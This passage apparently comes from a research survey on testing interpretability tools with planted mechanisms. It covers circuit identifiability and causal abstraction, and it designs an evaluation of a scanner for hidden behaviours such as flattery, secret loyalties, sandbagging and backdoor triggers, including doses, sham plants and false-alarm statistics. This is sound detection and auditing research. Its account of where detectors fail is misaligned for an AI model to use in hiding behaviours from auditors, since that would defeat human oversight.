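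The argument fails when a planted mechanism is harder for the tool to find than a natural one. InterpBench is probably an example. Plain EAP did badly on its networks, perhaps because their gradients are tiny, but in Mueller and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, the circuits EAP found preserved nearly all of the model's behaviour. A circuit can preserve behaviour without being the true one, but rejecting EAP because of InterpBench alone would have been hasty.

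Pando may be another example, at least for the logit lens. If damage to the models made the lens less effective, its failure there is weaker evidence of how it would do on an undamaged model. The gradient methods succeeded on the same models, so the models contained usable information about the rule, but that information may not have been in a form the logit lens could be expected to read.

Planting a mechanism late creates a further difficulty for SAEs. Zhong and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection Google had trained on Gemma 2 before anyone planted the rules. If a rule created a new feature, those SAEs could not contain it. A natural mechanism would not pose this problem, because the SAE would have been trained on a model that already had the mechanism. The problem may be small if fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features, and one could find out by training a new SAE on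 the planted model.

A failure is more convincing when it persists across different ways of planting, because a single kind of damage is then unlikely to explain it. Szablewski and colleagues tested models made with seven training methods and got so little useful signal from SAEs that they left them out of the main results. That strengthens the case against SAEs for this kind of audit, unless these SAEs were also trained before the behaviours were planted.

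## Is there a single true mechanism to recover?

Asking whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones assumes that a natural mechanism is a definite thing that a tool either finds or misses. This assumption is safe for RNA molecules and neural spikes, since a sample contains a certain number of RNA copies and a neuron fires or stays silent regardless of whether anyone measures them. But nobody can count the circuits in a language model without first deciding what a circuit consists of.

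*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits from five language models, using either whole components or single neurons as the units. The component circuits were consistent within each task, but unrelated tasks also had similar circuits, made up largely of the same MLP layers. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but they were also inconsistent within a task. Whether two tasks appear to share a mechanism could therefore depend on the choice of unit.

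Neuroscientists have this problem too when they study brain regions rather than neurons. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* describes how Glasser and colleagues divided the cortex into 180 areas in 2016, drawing boundaries where several independent kinds of measurement agreed. It suggests treating a circuit's boundary as well defined when several discovery methods agree on it. That is reasonable if the methods don't share a mistaken assumption.

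### Many explanations of one small network

Even at a fixed level of description, more than one answer may fit the evidence. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if only one value is compatible with everything they could observe. If an experiment measures only the sum of two numbers, the sum is identifiable but the numbers are not. A sum of 7 could come from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2, and repeating the experiment won't show which.

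Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations that pass the usual tests. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and where they are.

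Méloux and colleagues tested every part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.25 count as "true", but AND if the cutoff is 0.75. The interpretations of connected neurons had to be consistent, which ruled out some combinations. Even so, the circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

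They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its variables. They scored each placement by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different placements.

These totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms both passed the swap test perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

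When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more, so these results don't show how many explanations to expect in them.

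Two studies provide some direct evidence from real models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran a circuit discovery algorithm on Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the inputs led the algorithm to different circuits, but these were interchangeable.

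Different circuits can also mean that the model uses several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task sometimes worked poorly on another. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs helps to distinguish several mechanisms from several descriptions of one. If both circuits work on both sets of inputs, the model may have a single mechanism with several valid descriptions. If each works only on its own inputs, an answer key that lists just one of them is incomplete.

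### The limits of causal abstraction

The swap test comes from *causal abstraction*, a theory in which an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as matching changes to the network. To apply the theory, a researcher needs an *alignment map*, a rule for finding the variables in the activations. The simplest map assigns each variable to certain neurons. Researchers more often use a linear map, which lets a variable lie along any direction, but the theory doesn't require the map to be linear.

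Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm that solves a task can be a perfect match for any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The activations in every layer still distinguish every input from every other.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.
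- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make the result less surprising. If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's output from them, then output activations that make the network produce the same result. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

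Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of working out who received something. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights at every size. It also matched, less closely, the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which had not learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

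Flexible maps did not always succeed. In a separate test on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, an algorithm that starts by copying the first input scored only about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small to match this algorithm.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task and was near perfect only at the end of training. But the restriction relies on the assumption that the model stores the variable along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring it. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have been performing part of the task itself.

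Testing the map on new material is another safeguard. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and it scored low on others, which suggests it had memorised facts about particular names. Running the same analysis on random networks, as in the tests for dead salmons, would also expose a map that can match anything.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that the definition of causal abstraction is all or nothing. This also limits its use as a standard for grading tools, because it can't measure how good a partial explanation is. Researchers instead report the share of swaps that succeed, but that share depends on which swaps they try and how flexible the map is.

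### Components that cover for each other

A network may also have more than one way to produce the same output, in which case deleting an important component can change very little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this self-repair and illustrates it with a toy model. One component passes on the input u, so its output x equals u. A second component adds nothing while x = u, but adds u if x takes any other value. The final output is

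y = x + (second component's contribution).

If u is 5, the intact network outputs 5 + 0 = 5. Deleting the first component sets x to 0, and the output is still 0 + 5 = 5. A tool that deletes one component at a time would therefore score the first component as having no effect, although it was producing the whole output. The second component would get the same score, because it contributes nothing until the first fails.

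Deleting components in combination can reveal such backups. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, can summarise the results. A component's Shapley value is the average amount it improves the score when components are added one by one, taken over every possible order. Suppose a network scores 100 with either of two components, or both, and 0 with neither. Deleting either one alone leaves the score at 100, so both look worthless. But whichever component is added first raises the score by 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

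Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two approaches on a small network that played the video game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, versus 148 for random play. Deleting one particular neuron barely affected the score, but deleting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than deleting any other connection, even though deleting the neuron also removes that connection. When they deleted many combinations of neurons and calculated Shapley values, the same neuron ranked as the most important in the network.

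Backups also make tools harder to score, because a tool that correctly reports a second route is penalized if the answer key lists only the planted one. Strict interchange training reduces this risk, but fine-tuning a language model can't be relied on to do so.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Standard methods can fail even on a system whose mechanism is completely known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and wire. They treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong,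 Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip reads an instruction, decodes it, and uses it to move or combine numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the sums with adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to know whether the analyses would lead someone towards this hierarchy.

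In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 were essential for only one game. These do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game happened to need during start-up, so it would be naive to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

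This is a warning about the *double dissociation*, a test that *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends. If damaging A impairs task X but not Y, and damaging B impairs Y but not X, we can infer that neither A nor B is a general bottleneck, but not that A is specialised for X.

The other analyses also produced results that looked meaningful:

| Analysis | What it found | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
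| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
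| Checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Patterns matching the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

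The methods found some true things, and a researcher who only wanted to locate the clock signal would have been satisfied. Jonas and Kording judged the methods failures because they wanted a particular level of description, the one that engineering students learn. They already had the complete list of transistors and connections, which is also a true description, but it didn't explain the processor. Even when the ground truth is known at every level, researchers still have to choose which level a tool should recover.

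Some neuroscientists objected to comparing a chip with a brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains evolved, have many backup circuits, respond variably and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip is designed and runs separate software, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Methods that suit one may therefore not suit the other.

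Jonas and Kording anticipated much of this. They argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is smaller, has only one kind of part and always behaves the same way. They also acknowledge that they examined only start-up, and that experiments isolating a single operation would have been more informative.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, complains more specifically that they never tried stimulation. A researcher could learn what a transistor does by setting the voltages on one and watching the result. Doing the same to a few at a time would reveal the logic gates, and then larger modules such as adders. This seems a fair criticism of the choice of methods, but stimulation works best if one knows where a module begins and ends, and Benster doubts that anyone knows this for the brain.

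Artificial neural networks resemble the brain in some of these respects and the chip in others. Training produced them, they can have backups, and their weights serve as both program and machinery. But researchers can record and alter every part of them and make them respond identically every time. The chip contained modules because its designers had put them there, but a trained network may not divide into modules that a person would recognise.

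### What full access makes possible

The case for optimism is that full access lets researchers rule out many explanations they would otherwise have to accept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't distinguish them, but a magnet will. Explanations that no available experiment can tell apart form an *equivalence class*, and every new kind of experiment can split that class.

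Researchers can run as many experiments on identical copies of a neural network as their computing power allows. If two explanations predict different outcomes for an intervention, they can try it. A neuroscientist can't restore a damaged brain to its earlier state and repeat the experiment with different damage. Some of the 85 XOR circuits might fail a stricter test, because a circuit that computes XOR in isolation may not be the one that computes it in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to also account for the parts it leaves out.

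Even with more access, researchers still need to match their claims to the evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Changing a layer's activations may change how often the model refuses, but that doesn't show that this is the only mechanism for refusal, or that it will work the same way on a new kind of attack.

### Judging explanations by what they predict

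Some researchers conclude that interpretability shouldn't aim for a single true explanation. On this *pragmatic* view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a system. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position and treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, to be judged by how well it answers questions about interventions. The ground truth can then be a set of interventions that the tool hasn't seen, with a record of what each one did, instead of a list of the correct components. A tester can collect this from any network, including a large language model with no planted mechanism, by running the interventions. A tool that finds a backup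 route can also get credit if its explanation correctly predicts what happens when the main route fails.

The disagreement over misleading edits shows how the two views differ. In their reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that an explanation can still predict and control the model even if the edit works through a normally dormant route. That argument could satisfy someone who wants a reliable way to change the model's answer, but not someone who wants to know how the model normally reaches it. The interventions in a test therefore have to reflect what people will use the explanation for.

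The pragmatic view also doesn't solve the problem of multiple explanations, because two explanations can predict every tested intervention equally well and still disagree about the next one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this as a reason why explanations so often fail on new inputs, and recommends reporting how uncertain the explanations are. In the XOR network, for example, a researcher could report which predictions are shared by all the explanations that fit the tests, and where those explanations differ. The shared predictions are identifiable, like the sum of the two numbers, even if the mechanism is not.

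## How should a test with planted mechanisms be designed?

Suppose a company has built a scanner that reads a language model's activations and either raises an alarm or does not. After an alarm, it lists up to ten guesses about what is hidden in the model. An outside team wants to find out how well the scanner works. The scanner and its results are imaginary. Researchers have already used most of the steps the team needs, though rarely all in one test.

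The team and the developers should first agree on a claim that the test could refute. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "Finds hidden behaviours" is too vague to refute. A better claim is that the scanner, with no hint about what to look for, flags at least 80% of models with a hidden behaviour and at most 5% of models without one.

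The hints a test gives about the planted behaviour should depend on the method being tested. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, because a model that already has the behaviour learns it faster. Their method can check a suspicion but can't discover a behaviour that nobody suspected, so it needs a different test from a method that searches without hints.

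### Choosing a dose

If the team plants every behaviour at one strength, the scanner may look excellent or useless depending on what that strength happens to be. The team should instead use several doses, as laboratories do with RNA. A laboratory can measure how much RNA it adds, but nobody can measure how much of a behaviour a network contains. Three quantities could stand in for concentration:

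- the scale q of the added weights, where 0 leaves the original model and 1 is the full planted change
- the share of training examples that contain the behaviour
- the rate at which the behaviour appears in relevant conversations, meaning those designed to bring it out

None of these is proportional to how strongly the mechanism acts. Take a model that chooses between a flattering reply and an honest one, and suppose that its preference for flattery is 8q − 4. The probability of flattery is then

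rate = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 8q)).

Doubling q from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the rate from 12% to 50%, but doubling it again raises the rate only to 98%. The rate is also a poor measure of the mechanism, because between q = 0.75 and q = 1 the preference doubles from 2 to 4 while the rate rises only from 88% to 98%. In a real network, even the preference may not grow steadily with q, because changes in one layer alter what the next layer receives.

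The share of training examples can be even more misleading. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a copy of the original model on 30,000 lists, some from this source and the rest written normally for other users. When asked ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, the copy answered in German 58.7% of the time if 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking model, but never if none or all of them did. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training on only the planted lists links German to the task of writing numbers, while including normal lists for other users links it to the name.

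The scale of the weights is the most practical choice, because a single trained adapter can supply every dose. The team should also measure the behaviour's rate at each scale. Suppose it plants 48 behaviours, tests each at four scales and adds 60 clean models, with these results:

| Scale q | Relevant conversations that show the behaviour | Models with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean models) | 2% | 3 of 60 (5%) |
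| 0.125 | 5% | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| 0.25 | 12% | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33 of 48 (69%) |
| 1 | 98% | 45 of 48 (94%) |

A common form for a detection curve is

alarm rate = f + (m − f) / (1 + (c/q)^b),

where f is the false-alarm rate, m is the highest rate the scanner can reach, c is the scale at which the curve is halfway between them, and b sets its steepness. Values of 5%, 95%, 0.4 and 4 fit the table well. The curve reaches 80% at q = 0.6, which is the detection limit for 80% reliability. (If m were only 70%, no dose would reach 80% and there would be no such limit.)

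The flattery formula implies that a behaviour planted at q = 0.6 appears in 69% of relevant conversations. An auditor who had a few of these conversations would probably notice it without the scanner. A test run only at full strength would have given an impressive 94% and would not have shown this.

Dose series of this kind are a proposal for planted behaviours, but another kind of audit offers a close example. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a check for whether a model has an advantage on the published version of a benchmark, and plants advantages of known size in the results to find out what the check can detect. With 200 original questions, the check caught at least 95% of the ten-point advantages, but on a set of mathematics problems it caught only about half of the five-point ones. A clean result is therefore good evidence against a ten-point advantage but weak evidence against a five-point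 one.

### Doses and blanks in concept injection

Researchers already vary the dose when they test whether language models can notice changes to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) computed a direction for each of 50 words by taking the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added a multiple of one direction to its activations at a chosen layer, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. Here the model is the detector, the direction is the plant and the multiple is the dose.

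At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. The model usually missed weak injections and did best at strengths of 2 and 4. At high strengths, the concept dominated its output or the output became gibberish. A curve that only rises would fit such data badly, so the scanner's testers should check for a peak before fitting that kind of curve.

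The size of an injection also says little about its effect. Random directions went unnoticed until they were as long as a concept's direction at strength 8, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100. Three later experiments held the strength constant and changed something else:

- Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked a model which of nine sentences they had altered, and varied the layer of the injection.
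- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, varied the prompt, for example by adding a document about how a model might detect an injection.
- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports detection rates for 500 different concepts.

| What changed at a fixed strength | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer (Rubin and colleagues) | 37.7% | 89.6% |
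| Prompt (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | 39.9% |
| Concept (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 8.8% | 66.1% |

The last row splits the concepts by whether the model detected them less than 32% of the time and compares the two groups' averages, so some gap was inevitable. Even so, a detection limit for one concept could be badly wrong for another. Rubin and colleagues scaled their injections to the typical size of the activations, but they warn that this does not guarantee equal disruption in models from different stages of training.

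Interpreting these numbers requires trials without an injection. Before its later training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so the 40% is not evidence of detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a related problem in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger injections pushed it towards "yes" both when it was asked about injected thoughts and when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. A detection rate that rises with injection strength can therefore reflect a growing tendency to say yes.

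The scanner could have the same fault if any large change to a model's weights sets it off. To check this, the team needs *sham plants*, which are adapters trained in the same way but on harmless content. Kane and colleagues made such controls by training models on the same user prompts but always with good replies. Using shams at every dose would be new. If alarms on the shams rise with q, the team should subtract them at each scale rather than rely on one overall false-alarm rate.

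Another way to avoid this problem is to ask for a comparison. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and tested whether the model could tell which injection was stronger. A general tendency to say yes doesn't help with that question. Testers could likewise give the scanner a planted model and its sham and ask which one contains the planted mechanism.

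### How many models?

If a scanner raises false alarms on a share p of clean models, the probability of no alarms on n of them is (1 − p)^n. For p = 10% and n = 30, that is 4%. Zero alarms on 30 clean models therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only false-alarm rates above about 9.5%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models with no alarms, or 93 with a single alarm among them, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299 with no alarms.

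The imaginary scanner raised three alarms on 60 clean models. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 14%, so the developers have not shown that the true rate is at most 5%.

Experiments often include far more planted cases than clean ones. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran 61,575 trials with an injection and 30 without on one large model, and 50 without on another. Neither model gave a false alarm, which puts upper limits of 9.5% and 5.8% on their false-alarm rates. Those limits were low enough for the study's purpose, because the first model reported up to 54% of injections at the best layer, but they would be too high for a scanner meant to screen many models, most of them clean. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B gave three false alarms in 972 trials, for an upper limit of about 0.8%, but those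 trials all involved one model. Because a scanner judges whole models, testing it requires many clean models rather than many runs on a few.

The clean models should also be varied. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US programme on detecting hidden triggers in models, says that clean models can have natural weaknesses that look like planted triggers, and that these often caused false alarms.

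Counting the planted models takes more care, because copies of one behaviour are not independent. AuditBench's 56 models, for example, cover only 14 behaviours, with four models for each. If k models share each behaviour, N models are worth roughly

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results for models with the same behaviour. With N = 56 and k = 4, that is 56 if ρ is 0, about 22 if ρ is 0.5, and 14 if ρ is 1. Nobody knows ρ for a new tool, so it is safer to count behaviours.

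Counting behaviours rather than versions as independent cases makes the uncertainty much larger. Suppose a tool finds 12 of 14 behaviours, in all four versions of each. The 95% interval is about 74–93% if this is treated as 48 successes in 56 independent cases, but about 60–96% if it is treated as 12 in 14. Repeating the audits gives a more exact success rate for these 14 behaviours but no new information about a fifteenth. To get an interval of about ten percentage points either side of 85%, the team needs roughly 50 different behaviours.

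The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between tools. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the two strongest tools that read or alter activations each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. A fair coin gives at least eight heads in 14 flips about 40% of the time. Kane and colleagues distinguished all seven of their chosen AuditBench models from the original model. That result is compatible with a true success rate of 65%, and one original model isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. They say that they have not established their method's error rates.

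### Making and checking the plants

Before anyone runs the scanner, the team has to confirm that each model shows its planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues set two conditions in advance. A model had to show the behaviour in more than half its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and it had to do so more often than the original model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of 13 AuditBench models passed, although Sheshadri and colleagues had found the planted behaviours in these models with their own scenarios. The behaviours that failed the check included flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia.

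A scanner that found the seven and missed the other six would score 100% or 54%, depending on which check the team used. The team should therefore choose the check before seeing any results, and apply it only to models with the mechanism planted at full strength. Dropping low-dose models for weak behaviour would remove the cases that the detection curve is meant to cover.

A planted mechanism can have its intended effect and still be hard to detect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues confirmed that their direction for cats made the model talk about cats. Yet even with the prompt that worked best for identifying concepts, the model never picked out cats or bread from a list of nine concepts. The test should count such misses against the detector.

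Developers need planted mechanisms to practise on, separate from those used in the test. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) chose the layer and strength of its injections using a calibration set and no test data. It also used the calibration set to select the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. That selection is reasonable for studying how detection works, but choosing a scanner's test behaviours this way would overstate its recall.

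The test should use behaviours that the scanner's developers have not practised on, as well as new models. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models that covered six behaviours. Of the other 44 models, 12 had those same six behaviours, so only eight of the 14 behaviours were new to the tools. The team should also hold back at least one planting method.

Planting behaviours by several methods keeps the result from depending on the kind of trace that one method leaves. The TrojAI report found that the way a trigger was inserted significantly affected how well probes detected it. The team could randomly assign the 48 behaviours to four methods, 12 to each, but 12 are too few to compare the methods precisely. Planting every behaviour by every method would make the comparison fairer but would require four times as many models.

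If people interpret the scanner's output, they should see each behaviour at only one dose, since they might recognise it the second time. The team can rotate the doses across groups of behaviours, as Pine and colleagues did with RNA.

### Running and scoring the test

Three separate groups should plant the behaviours, develop the scanner and run it. The planters can choose at random which models to alter and keep the list secret, as in a blind injection. Clean models should come in the same file format as planted ones, because an extra adapter file would reveal which models were altered.

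Taylor and colleagues added a referee and held a trial game partly to look for leaks between the teams. They also set the conditions for success in advance. The auditors had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, and the referee had to judge their evidence against each accused model clear enough.

The team should score the scanner in stages, as in the tests of spike sorters:

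1. Does its output contain evidence of the behaviour, according to a judge who knows the answer?
2. Does it raise an alarm?
3. Does one of its guesses name the behaviour?
4. Does an auditor with the scanner find more than the same auditor without it, given equally many answers from the model?

A model or tool can detect something without naming it correctly. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the first model named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer, far less often than it noticed something. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 75% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured naming separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so that it only had to say which. The scanner's testers could likewise ask for guesses about every planted model, including those for which the scanner raised no alarm.

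With ten guesses, some will be right by luck or because the judge is lenient. The team can estimate how many by comparing each list of guesses with the behaviour planted in a different model. If the scanner names the right behaviour 25% of the time but matches the other model's behaviour 20% of the time, it has identified very little. This check doesn't cover false guesses in general. For those, the team would need fake candidates and the entrapment formulas.

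Excluding results also changes the score. Lederman and Mahowald calculated their detection rates from coherent replies only, because incoherent ones provide no evidence about introspection. For a scanner, however, a crash or an unreadable report counts as a failure. If a scanner produces readable reports on 40 of 48 models and raises an alarm on 36 of those, its detection rate is 75% (36 of 48), not 90% (36 of 40).

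### What to report

The last column of the checklist shows how common each step is in interpretability. "Occasional" means that a few studies have done it.

| What to report | What readers can conclude from it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the pass mark, fixed in advance | Nobody fitted the claim to the results | Occasional |
| How often each planted model and the original show the behaviour | A miss is the tool's failure and not a failed plant | Established |
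| The alarm rate at each dose, and the detection limit | How weak a planted behaviour the tool can find reliably | Varying the dose is established for injected concepts; a proposal for planted behaviours |
| Alarms on clean models, with an upper limit | The highest false-alarm rate that the data allow | Trials without injection are established; clean models in audits are occasional |
| Alarms on sham plants at each dose | Whether the tool detects the behaviour or just a change to the model | Occasional at full strength; a proposal at every dose |
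| The number of different behaviours, and an interval based on it | How well the result might hold for new behaviours of the same kind | Proposal |
| Results on behaviours and planting methods kept out of development | Whether tuning on familiar plants explains the success | Separate test models are occasional; keeping back whole planting methods is a proposal |
| Results for each planting method | Whether success depends on how the behaviour got there | Occasional |
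| Separate scores for evidence, alarms, names and the auditor's success | Which stage fails | Occasional |
| The same auditor's results without the tool, from equally many answers | How much the tool adds | Occasional |
| Who planted, who tested and what each of them knew | Whether knowledge of the answers could have influenced the result | Occasional |
| Every crash, exclusion and failed plant | Whether omissions raised the score | Proposal as a standard item |
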